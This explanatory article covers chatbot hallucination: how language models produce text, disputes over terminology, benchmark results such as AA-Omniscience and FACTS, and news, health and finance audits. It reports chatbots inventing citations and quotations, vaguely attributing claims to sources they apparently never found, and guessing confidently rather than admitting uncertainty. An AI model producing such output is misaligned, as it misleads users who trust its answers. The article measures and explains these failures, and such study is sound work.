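# Factual errors, missing sources and prompt sensitivity in AI chatbots

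## What is a chatbot doing when it answers, and which limits are at issue?

An AI chatbot is a program that answers typed requests in ordinary language. The best-known ones, such as OpenAI's ChatGPT, Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini, produce their answers with a language model, a program trained to predict the next piece of text. Users noticed early on that chatbots state false things with confidence, often give no source for a claim, and can answer differently when someone rewords a request. All three limits stem from how a language model produces text, although the products have changed a good deal since ChatGPT appeared in November 2022.

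### From predicted text to an answer

A language model works on tokens, which are short words or fragments of words. Given some text, it computes a score for every token in its vocabulary, and the scores are converted into probabilities for the next token. The software picks one token, adds it to the text and runs the model again. A three-hundred-word answer takes roughly four hundred rounds, none of which includes a separate step to check whether the text is factually correct.

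The scores depend on the model's weights, billions of numbers that developers set in stages. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment by more than 100 independent experts, describes these stages, starting with pretraining, in which the model processes immense numbers of examples from across the internet and an algorithm adjusts the weights whenever the model's predictions are wrong. This takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. Predicting the next word of a biography is easier if the weights somehow encode the dates of the person's life, so many facts end up in the weights as a by-product. A model's parametric knowledge is what it can state from its weights alone.

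A model fresh from pretraining only continues text. Given a question, it may produce more questions, because lists of questions are common on the web. Post-training teaches it to answer. In the post that launched ChatGPT, OpenAI (2022) explained that human trainers wrote conversations, playing both the user and the assistant, and the model learned to imitate them. Trainers then ranked alternative replies by quality. OpenAI used those rankings to train a second model to score replies, and adjusted ChatGPT towards the higher-scoring ones. Developers have since added rewards for correct results on tasks such as mathematics and programming, where software can check the answer.

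If the software always took the top-scoring token, the same prompt would nearly always give the same answer. Chatbots usually draw at random instead, in proportion to the probabilities, because the text then comes out more varied and more human. This drawing is sampling, and a setting known as temperature controls how adventurous it is. If token $i$ has score $z_i$ and the temperature is $T$, its probability is

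$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

In *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, Farquhar and colleagues (2024) asked a model for the target of the cancer drug sotorasib. Given identical instructions, it sometimes answered KRAS G12C, which is correct, and sometimes KRAS G12D, which is wrong. If the score for the final "C" were 2 higher than the score for "D" and no other token mattered, the model would pick the correct letter about 88% of the time at a temperature of 1, 98% at 0.5 and 73% at 2. Lowering the temperature makes the answer more consistent but does not make the higher-scoring letter more likely to be correct. If "D" had the higher score, a low temperature would make the model repeat the mistake almost every time.

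A model works only from its weights and its context window, which is the text it can take in at once. That text includes the user's message, the conversation so far and any document the user has pasted in. It usually opens with a system prompt, standing instructions from the company or developer that the user normally doesn't see. A system prompt might give the current date, set a tone and list the tools available. The window has a fixed size. For web search, OpenAI's developer documentation lists it as 128,000 tokens, about the length of a long novel.

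A tool is a program outside the model, such as a search engine or a calculator. The model cannot run a tool itself, so it writes a request in an agreed format, called a tool call. The surrounding software runs the tool and adds the result to the context window, and the model continues predicting from there.

The model and the product are different things, and evidence about one may not hold for the other. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives GPT-5 as an example of a model and ChatGPT as an example of a system, which combines several models with a chat interface, web access and other components. Another company can use the same model in a customer-service chatbot with its own instructions and no search. A test of the model alone shows what is in the weights, but it is only indirect evidence of what someone using the app will see.

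### One question, answered twice

If a user asks a chatbot with no search tool when the mathematician Claude Shannon was born, the model generates an answer from the system prompt and question in its context window, without looking anything up. Once the text reads "Claude Shannon was born on", nearly all the probability should fall on "April", then on "30", then on "1916", because many pages in the pretraining text gave that date. The procedure is the same for an obscure engineer. Unless post-training has made an admission of ignorance the likelier continuation, the model will still produce some month after "born on", and the sentence will read just as smoothly.

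With search, the model first writes a tool call containing a query. In the search service of AWS, Amazon's cloud business, each result is just a title, a web address and a snippet of text. In the Shannon example from Anthropic's developer documentation, the search returns his Wikipedia article, and the chatbot then answers that he was born on April 30, 1916, in Petoskey, Michigan. The answer includes a citation with the page's address, its title and the passage that supports the statement. The model is still predicting tokens, but the date is now in its input, and repeating it is much easier than reconstructing it from the weights. The gain depends on the search finding a good page and the answer reflecting it accurately.

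A chatbot with a search tool does not always use it. In OpenAI's current interface for developers, the model may or may not search, depending on the prompt, while an older interface always retrieves pages before answering. Anthropic says that Claude searches when a request depends on information that is current, changing or outside its training data. Shannon's birthday is none of these, so a chatbot with full web access may answer the question from memory. The clearest sign of this for the reader is that the answer has no links.

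### The kinds of error

The most familiar error is a false statement about the world. *Hallucinating with AI* (Osler, 2025) gives the example of Google's chatbot Bard, which in 2023 credited the James Webb Space Telescope with the first images of planets outside the solar system. Other telescopes had taken such images years before.

A chatbot can also contradict a document it has just been given. In April 2025 the law firm Latham & Watkins, acting for Anthropic, used Claude to format legal citations, and Claude introduced errors that came to light in court. A reader can catch such errors without legal knowledge by comparing the output with the input. Researchers often distinguish errors of *factuality*, which conflict with verifiable knowledge, from errors of *faithfulness*, which conflict with the source or the instructions. *On Hallucinations in Artificial Intelligence–Generated Content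 for Nuclear Medicine Imaging* (2026) makes this distinction. A summary can be faithful but false if it repeats an error in the supplied document, and it is unfaithful if it corrects that error without saying so.

A fabricated reference is a citation to a work or web address that never existed. In the standard example, *Mata v. Avianca*, a New York attorney used ChatGPT for legal research, and a federal judge found that the resulting brief contained invented citations and quotations. Citing a real work that does not support the claim is a different fault. A reader can detect an invented work by searching for its title, but has to read a real one to check whether it supports the claim.

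A chatbot can also give an outdated fact, one that was true when the training text was written. For example, Google has renamed its Bard chatbot Gemini. A model whose training text stopped in 2023 would still give the old name unless a search or the system prompt supplied the new one.

"I don't know" doesn't belong under any of these headings, though a test that counts only right answers will mark it as a failure. In *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026) argue that researchers should separate it from confident error because, unlike a confident falsehood, an admission of doubt warns the reader. They examined text-based papers with "hallucination" in the title from five leading conferences and found that only 35% defined the term as a confident or plausible error. Of 24 first authors who answered their survey, 23 agreed that the two should be separate, and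 4 said their own work had separated them. Two published "hallucination rates" may therefore measure different things.

### The quarrel over the word "hallucination"

Many of the objections to the word "hallucination" come from psychiatry, where it already has a meaning. In *ChatGPT*, an editorial in *Schizophrenia*, the journal he edits, Emsley (2023) describes asking the chatbot for literature on the thalamus and antipsychotic drugs. It supplied five references. One was a real study on a different matter, and he could not trace three of the other four, whose identification numbers led to unrelated papers. When he asked ChatGPT to check one of the references, it twice apologised and gave another wrong one. It also misreported genuine papers, including his own. Emsley points out that hallucinations are false perceptions. He calls the chatbot's errors "fabrications and falsifications", terms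 he took from the official American definitions of research misconduct.

Those terms suggest intent, and Emsley allowed that "confabulation" would be better if one assumes no malice. In psychiatry, this means producing false details, often to fill a gap in memory, without meaning to deceive. In *Hallucination or Confabulation?*, Smith, Greaves and Panch (2023) make the full case for the term, arguing that a language model has no sensory experience that could go wrong but does build plausible accounts from learned patterns. They concede that the word is less widely understood. The American standards agency NIST nevertheless adopted it in its guidance on generative AI, where the term covers false content, departures from the input and contradictions of earlier statements in the same exchange.

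A blunter proposed term is "bullshit", which the philosopher Harry Frankfurt defined as speech by someone who does not care whether it is true. *AI's Bullshitting Obscures Who's to Blame for Its Mistakes*, a 2024 opinion article in Scientific American, contrasts chatbots with Macbeth, who sees an imaginary dagger. Macbeth's eyes normally connect him to the world and have failed him once, whereas a chatbot only ever produces humanlike text, even when the text is true. The article warns that "hallucination" misleads the public about the technology, invites people to treat programs as persons and shifts blame away from programmers and users. Its central observation is correct, since the same process produces both true and false sentences. Its further claim that this process is never directly tied to the world fits pretraining better than current products, which may have been trained with rewards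 for checkable answers and may have the relevant page in their context window.

All the substitutes for "hallucination" share the fault that their backers find in it, which is that they describe chatbots in human terms. "Bullshit" implies a failure to care about truth, but caring about truth, or failing to, is as human a trait as perceiving. Osler reports that the philosophers Gunkel and Coghlan made this point against "bullshit", though they defended metaphor in general and preferred "hallucinate" or "confabulate".

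"Confabulation" is also confusing in practice because technical papers have given it nearly opposite meanings. Farquhar and colleagues use it for answers that are wrong and arbitrary, like the sotorasib answer that changed from one run to the next. Kim and colleagues use it for confident errors that persist through every rewording and sampling setting they try. They call an error that goes away under some rewording or setting a "semantic illusion", a category that would include the sotorasib mistake.

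"Hallucination" is still the common term, but its meaning has widened. In earlier research on language software, it mostly meant text that was unfaithful to a given source. Later it also came to include false statements about the world. In this broader sense, a hallucination is a plausible statement by a model that is false or that its source does not support.

### What OpenAI admitted in 2022, and what has changed

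OpenAI acknowledged two of the three limits at launch. Its launch post listed "plausible-sounding but incorrect or nonsensical answers" first among the limitations and gave three reasons why they would be hard to fix. Reinforcement learning, the stage that used the trainers' rankings, had no source of truth. Training the model to be more cautious made it decline questions it could answer correctly. Imitating human trainers misled the model, because the ideal answer depends on what the model knows, but the trainers wrote from what they knew themselves.

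The next item on the list was sensitivity to "tweaks to the input phrasing" and to repeating the same prompt. OpenAI wrote that ChatGPT might claim not to know an answer, then give it correctly after a slight rephrasing. OpenAI also admitted that the model usually guessed what an ambiguous question meant, when ideally it would have asked. Missing sources were not on the list.

The post contrasted this with progress over an earlier model, InstructGPT. When asked about the time Christopher Columbus came to the US in 2015, InstructGPT replied that he had been very excited to be there. ChatGPT pointed out that he died in 1506, then offered to describe an imaginary visit.

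That first ChatGPT answered from its weights, and the underlying model had finished training in early 2022. Web search is the largest change since. OpenAI's documentation now describes models that can search the web, open a page and look for a passage in it, and that include links in their answers by default. Developers who display web results must make those links prominent and clickable. They can also request the full list of addresses the model consulted, which is often longer than the list of links in the answer. Deep research modes are meant for bigger questions. Microsoft says that in its version, the model opens and reads many pages over several minutes, then writes a long answer with citations.

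The other large change is that developers have trained models to reason before answering, by writing out intermediate steps called a "chain of thought". The *International AI Safety Report 2026* illustrates this with a riddle about something that is dark in the morning light, lives up high until it is ground and sits dry until it is drowned. A model without reasoning answered "a sugar cube" and explained at length why this fitted. A reasoning model compared a pencil, coffee beans and a candle with the clues and chose the coffee bean. Reasoning also lets a model read one set of search results and then refine its next query.

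Neither change had removed the old limits when that report appeared in February 2026. According to the report, most experts agreed that AI could not produce text free of false statements "with very high reliability". The report also noted that systems still gave inconsistent outputs for identical or similar inputs. Its evidence dates from before December 2025, when GPT-5 was among the leading models. OpenAI's documentation now recommends GPT-6.2 Astra.

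## How often do models state false facts when tested?

The most direct measurement is a closed-book test, in which testers ask a model short factual questions without giving it a search tool or documents, then compare its replies with known answers. The result depends on how many facts the model's weights store and how often the model guesses when a fact is missing. The questions are usually harder than those people ask in daily life.

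### How AA-Omniscience works

Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, runs a closed-book test called AA-Omniscience. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025) describe the original version in *AA-Omniscience*. An automated agent wrote 6,000 questions from authoritative sources on 42 topics in business, law, health, software engineering, the sciences and the humanities. Each question has one short answer. The agent rewrote or dropped ambiguous questions. For example, "Which case addressed remoteness of damage in contract law?" could have many answers, so the agent changed it to ask about a Privy Council case decided in 2020. The company also tried the questions on models from many developers to make sure the final set was hard.

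An instruction before each question tells the model to answer only if it is confident, because abstaining is better than being wrong. A second model grades the reply. One question asks for the heating value of a type of coal coke, in million Btu per short ton, to one decimal place. "24.8" is correct, "25" is partially correct because it lacks the required decimal place, and "28.0" is incorrect. If the model replies that it isn't certain, the question counts as not attempted.

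Let $c$, $p$, $i$ and $a$ be the percentages of questions with correct, partially correct, incorrect and unattempted answers, so that they add up to 100. The test has three measures:

$$\text{accuracy} = c \qquad \text{net score} = c - i \qquad \text{hallucination rate} = \frac{i}{p+i+a} = \frac{i}{100-c}$$

The net score runs from −100 to 100, and a model that scores zero is wrong as often as it is right. The hallucination rate covers only the questions that the model did not answer correctly. It is the share of those questions that got a false answer rather than a partial answer or an "I don't know".

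In October 2026 Artificial Analysis moved to version 1.1, which has 3,000 questions. The company removed questions that no longer separate good models from weaker ones because so many models now answer them correctly. It also removed 600 previously published questions, corrected faulty questions and added new ones. Most models score lower on the new set, so scores from the two versions are not directly comparable.

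### Why 79% correct can mean a 57% hallucination rate

Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 leads the current board of Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*. At its highest setting it answers 79% of the questions correctly and has a net score of 67. The difference between the two figures is the share of wrong answers, which is 12%. That leaves 9% that were partial or unattempted. The hallucination rate is therefore

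$$\frac{79-67}{100-79} = \frac{12}{21} \approx 57\%$$

Because the published figures are whole numbers, the true rate could be anywhere from about 51% to 63%.

Fable 5.2 gave false answers to 12% of the questions, and about 13% of its answers were wrong if partial answers are left out. Readers could easily misread its "57% hallucination rate" as meaning that more than half of its answers were false.

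Google's Gemini 4 Argon and Gemini 4 Carbon share the lowest hallucination rate on the board, 4%. But Argon answers fewer questions correctly than Fable 5.2, with an accuracy at least 14 points or so lower. Fable 5.2 has the three highest net scores, at different settings, and the third is 64, so Argon's net score is at most 64. With a 4% hallucination rate, that score would require an accuracy of $(64+4)/1.04$, or about 65%. At that accuracy, Argon would give a false answer to about 1.4 questions in 100 and a partial answer or none to about 34.

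In this pair, the model with the higher hallucination rate does state more falsehoods. That need not be so, because the rate depends on how many questions are left in the denominator. In the first round of tests, in November 2025, Anthropic's small model Claude 4.5 Haiku had one of the lowest rates, 26%, while OpenAI's GPT-5 at a high setting had a rate of 81%. But Haiku answered only 16% of questions correctly, against 39% for GPT-5, and it answered about 22% wrongly. Of the answers that were clearly right or wrong, 58% of Haiku's were wrong, against 56% of GPT-5's. A user who asked both models the same hard questions and believed every answer would have been misled by about the same share of answers from each, though Haiku would have declined to answer far more often.

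The most useful figure depends on how the answer will be used. A person who tends to believe a chatbot needs to know what share of its answers are wrong, which none of the three published measures gives directly. The hallucination rate is more useful to a developer whose software runs a web search whenever the model declines to answer, because a confident error would not trigger the search. Jackson and colleagues suggest models like Haiku for this kind of work. Someone trying to recall a name they would recognise on sight can use accuracy, because a wrong guess does them little harm. Artificial Analysis gives accuracy twice the weight of the hallucination rate in its overall ranking of models.

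If a wrong answer does $k$ times as much harm as a right answer does good, a model's value to the user is $c - k\,i$. The published net score sets $k$ at 1. Fable 5.2 is then worth $79 - 12k$, and Argon, at its ceiling of 65% accuracy, is worth $65 - 1.4k$. The two are equal when $k$ is about 1.3. If Argon's accuracy were only 50%, they would be equal when $k$ is about 2.9. Fable 5.2 is the better choice for quick background reading, where errors do little harm. For a drug dose that nobody will check, $k$ might be 10 or more. At 10, Fable 5.2 would be worth −41, and Argon would be worth 51 at its ceiling or 30 at 50% accuracy. These values apply only to questions as hard as those in the test, answered without search.

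### FACTS and SimpleQA Verified

Google DeepMind's *FACTS Benchmark Suite* (2025) covers more than memory. Google built it with Kaggle, a platform for data-science competitions, which keeps about half of the questions in most parts private so that developers cannot train on them. It has four parts:

- *Parametric* is a closed-book test of 2,104 trivia questions that Wikipedia can answer, such as who played harmonica on the theme song of *The Rockford Files*.
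- *Search* has 1,884 questions, and every model gets the same web search tool. One question asks for the sum of the birth years of three Olympic boxers, whom the model must first identify.
- *Multimodal* has 1,522 questions about pictures, such as the genus of an insect in a photograph. An answer has to be complete as well as correct.
- *Grounding* tests whether an answer stays faithful to material supplied in the prompt.

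The FACTS score is the average accuracy across the four parts. At the launch in December 2025, Google's Gemini 3 Pro scored highest of 15 leading models, at 68.8%. Scores were generally lowest on the picture questions.

A score of 68.8 does not imply a hallucination rate of 31.2%, because the remainder also includes other failures, such as incomplete descriptions of a picture, and averages tasks with and without search. The scores for the separate parts are more informative. Between Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro, the error rate fell by 35% on the Parametric part and by 55% on the Search part.

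Recall also improved on SimpleQA Verified, another closed-book test with short answers. Google DeepMind reports that accuracy rose from 54.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 72.1% for Gemini 3 Pro. The share of questions without a correct answer therefore fell from 45.5% to 27.9%, a relative drop of 39%, close to the 35% drop on FACTS Parametric.

The tests don't agree on the level of accuracy, though. On AA-Omniscience, Gemini 3 Pro beat the previous leader in accuracy, xAI's Grok 4, by 14 points, according to The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark*. Grok 4 scored 39%, so Gemini 3 Pro scored about 53%. On SimpleQA Verified it scored 72.1%, about 19 points higher, although it had no search in either test. The percentage of facts a model gets right therefore applies only to a given set of questions.

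### What moves a score besides the model

The difficulty of the questions, which the testers choose, has the largest effect on the results. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* (2025), which announced the benchmark's first results, reported that all but three models were more likely to hallucinate than to answer correctly on questions chosen to be difficult. An easier set would have given every model a better score, and a harder one could have put all of them below zero. Version 1.1 kept the test difficult by removing questions that had become too easy. This keeps the test useful for ranking models, but makes the scores unsuitable as estimates of how often models make errors in everyday use. Journalists and doctors have tried to measure that by asking the chatbots themselves ordinary questions.

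The leading model also varied by subject. In the first results, Anthropic's Claude 4.1 Opus led in law, software engineering and the humanities, GPT-5.1 in business, and Grok 4 in health and science. A model's overall score can therefore be a poor guide for someone who only asks about medicine.

The instruction to abstain probably makes the models look more reliable than they are in ordinary use. Few people tell a chatbot that they prefer no answer to a wrong one, and a model that declines to answer under this instruction may well guess without it.

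A program could also rank high on the net score by declining every question, as Jackson and colleagues acknowledge. It would score zero, which would have put it fourth out of 36 models in November 2025. The most cautious model tested still attempted 42% of the questions.

Automatic grading is a less visible source of error. Jackson and colleagues first used Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, which agreed more closely with human graders than the alternatives they tried. Artificial Analysis has since changed the grader twice. It switched to Gemini 3 Flash after Gemini 2.5 Flash was withdrawn, and to OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna in August 2026.

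Claude Fable 5's scores before and after the second change suggest how much this can matter. In June 2026 Artificial Analysis (2026) gave the model a net score of 40, and the news site The Decoder reported its hallucination rate as 55%. These figures imply that about 61% of its answers were correct and 21% were wrong. In September Artificial Analysis (2026) put the same model's accuracy at 65.4% and its hallucination rate at 63.6%, which implies that 22% of its answers were wrong. The share of wrong answers had hardly changed, but the hallucination rate rose by almost nine points because more answers were counted as correct, which made the denominator smaller. A more lenient grader would produce this pattern if it accepted as correct some answers that the previous grader had marked as partial.

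Claude Opus 5's hallucination rate shifted similarly. The Decoder reported a rate of 50% and attributed it to the model's readiness to answer when uncertain. Artificial Analysis later listed the model with an accuracy of 61% and a net score of 37, which implies a rate of about 62%. Neither case proves that the grader caused the shift, but a ten-point difference between hallucination rates published months apart may be unrelated to the models.

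A model's score on the leaderboard can include another model's answers. Anthropic's safety system can pass flagged messages to another model, and Artificial Analysis leaves this mechanism on. In the June tests of Fable 5, Claude Opus 4.8 handled about 8% of the tasks across all of Artificial Analysis's tests. Most were science questions, including some from AA-Omniscience, so a small part of Fable 5's score comes from Opus 4.8's answers. The current leaderboard also lists Fable 5.2 with a fallback.

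A developer could train a model on a test's published questions, deliberately or not. When it launched the new set, Artificial Analysis compared 86 models' results on the public and private questions of version 1.1, and the average net scores differed by 0.2 points. The public questions were still new, so the comparison mainly shows that the two groups are equally hard. If models later score much higher on the public questions, that will be a sign that those questions were in their training data.

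### From late 2025 to late 2026

Models improved greatly over the year, mostly because they could answer more questions correctly. The table gives percentages for some leading models on AA-Omniscience. The shares of wrong answers are calculated from the published accuracy and either the net score or the hallucination rate. The fifth column excludes partial answers.

| Model | Results from | Correct, of all questions | Wrong, of all questions | Wrong, of right and wrong answers | Hallucination rate |
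|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 (high) | November 2025 | 39 | 49 | 56 | 81 |
| Claude 4.1 Opus | November 2025 | 36 | 31 | 46 | 48 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | late 2025 | 53 | 40 | 43 | 85 |
| Claude Fable 5 | September 2026 | 65 | 22 | 25 | 64 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | September 2026 | 67 | 24 | 26 | 73 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | late 2026, version 1.1 | 79 | 12 | 13 | 57 |

On the original questions, the best accuracy rose from 39% in the first results to 67% in September 2026. The best net score rose from 4.8 to 44, which Artificial Analysis recorded for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. A change of grader may account for a few of those points, but not for most of the rise. Fable 5.2 then reached 79% accuracy on version 1.1, 12 points above Fable 5.1. Most models score lower on that version, so the 12-point difference probably understates the improvement.

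The hallucination rate has no such trend. The rate for Anthropic's leading model was 48% at the start of the period and 57% at the end, and it was higher in between. These models learned many more facts but still guessed at about half or more of the questions they could not answer correctly. For example, Fable 5.1 answered nearly 2% more of the questions correctly than Fable 5 did, but also nearly 2% more of them wrongly, so the two had the same net score.

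Google's models changed in the opposite way. When Gemini 3 Pro didn't get a question right, it gave a wrong answer roughly 85% of the time instead of declining. Less than a year later, the rate for Gemini 4 Argon was 4%. Earlier leaderboards had rates that low, but the lowest, 1%, belonged to MiniCPM5-1B, a tiny model that holds few facts and can reach 1% only by declining almost everything. Argon is far more capable. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) reports that it equalled GPT-6 Astra on the company's overall index of ability, and attributes its gains partly to fewer hallucinations. A model can therefore be among the most capable and still decline most of the questions it would otherwise get wrong.

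## How often are chatbots wrong on everyday questions?

Most people ask easier questions than those in closed-book tests, and they use products that can search the web. Newsrooms, charities and researchers have audited these products by asking them ordinary questions and judging the answers. Between about a fifth and more than half of the answers had a serious fault, depending on the audit, but these faults ranged from invented rules to missing links.

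### The EBU and BBC study of news answers

The broadest of these audits is *News Integrity in AI Assistants*, which the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an alliance of public broadcasters, ran with the BBC and published in October 2025. Twenty-two broadcasters in 18 countries, working in 14 languages, tested ChatGPT, Microsoft's Copilot, Google's Gemini and Perplexity, a chatbot built around web search. All of them asked the same 30 questions, such as "Who is the Pope?" and "How did Trump calculate the tariffs?", and some added questions about local news. The organisers drew the shared questions from what audiences search for and did not select them for difficulty. 271 journalists judged more than 3,000 answers without knowing which assistant had produced them. The main percentages are based on the 2,709 answers to the shared questions.

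The broadcasters used the free versions at default settings between 24 May and 10 June 2025, when these ran on GPT-4o for ChatGPT and Gemini 2.5 Flash for Gemini. The journalists rated each answer on accuracy, sourcing, separation of fact from opinion, context and any slant it added to a broadcaster's reporting. They called an inaccuracy "significant" if it could materially mislead the reader, and recorded smaller ones as "some issues".

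By this standard, 45% of the answers had at least one significant issue, and 81% had at least a minor one. Sourcing was the most common problem, with significant issues in 31% of answers, followed by accuracy at 20% and missing context at 14%. An answer with every fact right but no link to a source would count towards the 45%, so that figure is not the share of answers that were false.

The table shows the percentage of each assistant's answers with a significant issue. The accuracy column is calculated from the EBU's counts and excludes errors in quotations, which lowers its total from 20% to 17%.

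| Assistant | Any significant issue | Sourcing | Accuracy, without quotations | Context |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini | 76 | 72 | 14 | 13 |
| Copilot | 37 | 15 | 18 | 23 |
| ChatGPT | 36 | 24 | 20 | 10 |
| Perplexity | 30 | 15 | 16 | 10 |
| All four | 45 | 31 | 17 | 14 |

Gemini made the fewest significant factual errors but had by far the worst overall result, because of problems with its sources. In 42% of its answers it gave no link to a specific page, and in 54% it credited information to a source wrongly or in a way nobody could check, with phrases such as "sources such as RTBF say". No other assistant did this in more than 4% of its answers. The test may have encouraged such phrases, because each question began with a request to use the broadcaster's own material where possible. The EBU suspects that Gemini worded its answers to fit this request without finding the pages. Few ordinary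 users would add such a request, so the 72% figure for Gemini's sourcing problems may overstate how often they would have encountered them. Without Gemini, the share of answers with any significant issue falls from 45% to about 34%, and the share with a sourcing issue from 31% to 18%.

The other assistants also had sourcing faults, the most basic being links to pages that did not contain the claim. The Tow Center, a journalism research centre at Columbia University, has tested news citations separately.

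Many of the factual errors came from old information. In late May 2025 ChatGPT, Copilot and Gemini all named Francis as the current pope, although he had died in April and Leo XIV had succeeded him. Copilot's answer included the date of Francis's death. Other errors were invented, as when Perplexity answered a question about a strike by refuse collectors in Birmingham with two quotations that the BBC could not find anywhere and a third that had been altered. Of the 1,053 answers that contained direct quotations, 12% had significant errors in the quotations.

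Results varied widely by subject. Not counting sourcing problems, 9% of answers about how many countries would host the 2026 World Cup had a significant issue, compared with 47% of answers about the death toll of the Myanmar earthquake. A search for a rising death toll returns pages from several dates, each correct when it was written, and the assistants often mixed up the figures.

The share of answers with a significant issue also varied by broadcaster, from 26% to 67%, and the share with significant inaccuracies ranged from 8% to 40%. This may be partly because assistants are weaker in some languages, but some newsrooms may also have judged more harshly, and each reviewed only about 120 answers to the shared questions. The EBU warns against using the study to compare countries.

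### Had the assistants improved?

The BBC had audited the same four assistants in December 2024. According to The Decoder's *AI assistants fail basic fact-checking in BBC news study*, 45 BBC journalists judged answers to 100 news questions in that first round. In the BBC's own results, the share of answers with a significant issue fell from 51% in the first round to 37% in the second. In the second round, the share was still about half for Gemini and around a third for the others.

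The comparison uses 362 answers from the first round and 237 from the second. With samples of that size, chance alone would rarely produce a 14-point drop, but it could explain the smaller drop in the share of answers with significant inaccuracies, from 31% to 25%. The first round used paid versions of ChatGPT, Copilot and Perplexity and the second used free ones, which probably made the later results worse. But the organisers had to choose the second round's questions further in advance, so fewer concerned breaking news, which probably helped the assistants.

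Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (July 2026) quoted the October 2025 figures alongside a Reuters Institute survey in which 10% of respondents used chatbots for news.

### News and civic questions in 2026

For *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, staff at the British fact-checking charity Full Fact put the same 22 questions to leading chatbots every day for ten weeks. The questions ranged from simple facts to contested civic topics such as voter ID and support for asylum seekers. Full Fact's *A benchmark for AI to build trust* gave mid-October 2026 as the scheduled date for the first report, so the answers probably date from that summer and autumn.

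Fact checkers annotated the answers by hand, using five criteria:

- *Factuality* asks whether the claims are verifiably accurate and reflect the evidence.
- *Transparency* covers good sources, admissions of uncertainty and a clear line between fact and opinion.
- *Timeliness* asks whether the information is current, and whether the chatbot recognises that its knowledge may be out of date.
- *Consistency* means giving materially the same answer from day to day and when the wording changes.
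- *Civic responsibility* means balance on democratically important questions, without spreading misinformation.

These criteria are broader than factual error. A true answer can fail on transparency, for instance, if it gives no source.

Full Fact calls the results mixed. The chatbots answered many questions reliably and accurately, and none repeated the central falsehood behind the more sensitive civic questions. But some presented old information as current or missed a change in a policy or an official figure, which matters when the answer concerns someone's rights or benefits. Several gave one answer for the whole United Kingdom where England, Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland have different rules. For example, an answer about prescription charges that is right for England is wrong for Scotland, where prescriptions are free. Readers have little reason to doubt such an answer, because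 everything in it may be true in another part of the country.

The chatbots also varied in how clearly they attributed claims to sources. In a few cases their answers were inconsistent, and one model failed to give a coherent answer. An audit that asks each question once would record either a pass or a failure in these cases, depending on when it asked. The Open Data Institute likewise found that answers varied widely when it tested models on questions about British public services.

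Forum AI's *Introducing NewsBench*, an audit of chatbot answers on news and politics, reports that about 30% contained at least one verifiable factual error, such as a wrong date, number or attribution. The rate was 9% for ChatGPT, 25% for Gemini, 41% for Claude and 43% for Grok. Experts judged more than 12,500 answers before the 2026 American midterm elections, according to Anchor Change's *Voters are using AI to fact check*, whose author was one of them. Good sources evidently do not guarantee an accurate answer, since Claude had the best average score for source quality but its answers contained errors more than four times as often as ChatGPT's.

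The think tank Demos found factual errors in 34.1% of AI answers about elections, according to Local Government Lawyer's *Thinktank urges Government to close regulatory gap on “unreliable” AI services*. The errors included a wrong election date, a candidate who did not exist and an invented expenses scandal. Demos tested ChatGPT, Gemini, Grok, Google's AI Overviews and the companion chatbot Replika, and their reliability differed greatly.

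The American broadcaster NPR got a more favourable result when it tested chatbots on foreign propaganda with NewsGuard, a company that rates news sources. Abu-Fadel (2026) explains in *AI chatbots beat search engines at spotting foreign propaganda, NPR test finds* that they wrote 30 questions based on false stories spread by China, Iran and Russia, and put them to six chatbots and four search engines. One question was why Ukraine had bombed a monastery in Kyiv that Russia had in fact shelled. Huo (2026) reports in *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* that the chatbots mostly debunked the falsehoods and did better than the search engines. The AI summaries above search results did worse.

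A year earlier, NewsGuard (2025) had found that ten leading chatbots repeated false claims 35% of the time when asked about controversial news topics, up from 18% in August 2024. Much of that rise had to do with refusals, which fell from 31% of questions to zero over the same year, according to NewsGuard figures cited by the EBU. The share of replies that neither declined nor repeated the falsehood therefore also rose, from 51% to 65%. Among the questions the chatbots did answer, though, the share of replies with a false claim rose from about 26% to 35%.

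### Health and money

One of the most alarming figures comes from an audit of chatbots' medical answers, published in BMJ Open in April 2026. Its data are also among the oldest, as the researchers collected them in February 2025, before the EBU study. BMJ Group's *Half of answers to evidence based questions “somewhat” or “highly” problematic* describes how they gave the publicly available versions of ChatGPT, Gemini, Grok, Meta AI and the Chinese chatbot DeepSeek 50 prompts on cancer, vaccines, stem cells, nutrition and athletic performance. An answer was "problematic" if it could plausibly steer a layperson towards ineffective treatment, or cause harm if followed without professional guidance.

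Of the 250 answers, 30% were somewhat problematic and 20% highly problematic. The chatbots did best on vaccines and cancer. The overall quality of the answers did not differ significantly between chatbots. The chatbots declined to answer only two questions, and none gave a fully accurate list of references.

The researchers deliberately wrote prompts to push the chatbots towards misinformation or bad advice, and they acknowledge that this may have overstated how common such answers are. Open-ended prompts, which typically asked for a list, accounted for 40 of the roughly 50 highly problematic answers. The audit is therefore good evidence that the chatbots of early 2025 gave dangerous answers when prompts pushed them to, but it does not measure the error rate for ordinary health questions, least of all for current chatbots.

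The British company Saturn published a larger and much more recent audit, on personal finance, in September 2026. *AI chatbots give wrong financial answers most of the time, study finds* (Randall, 2026) reports that Saturn put 121 questions to 18 free and paid models from the ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Copilot ranges, five times each. An answer passed only if it contained every required figure, rule, warning and deadline. On average 43% of answers passed. The rate was 54% on the easiest questions, which involved no calculation, and 12% on the hardest, which combined several tax rules.

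More than half of the failures were incomplete answers, while 6.1% were invented rules and 2.3% were outdated guidance. At an overall failure rate of 57%, roughly 3 or 4 answers in every 100 contained an invented rule, and about 1 contained outdated guidance. The strict standard is defensible because an answer that leaves out a deadline can cost a saver money, but "wrong 57% of the time" is a misleading summary of the results. Saturn sells AI to financial advisers, so it has an interest in showing that general chatbots are a poor substitute.

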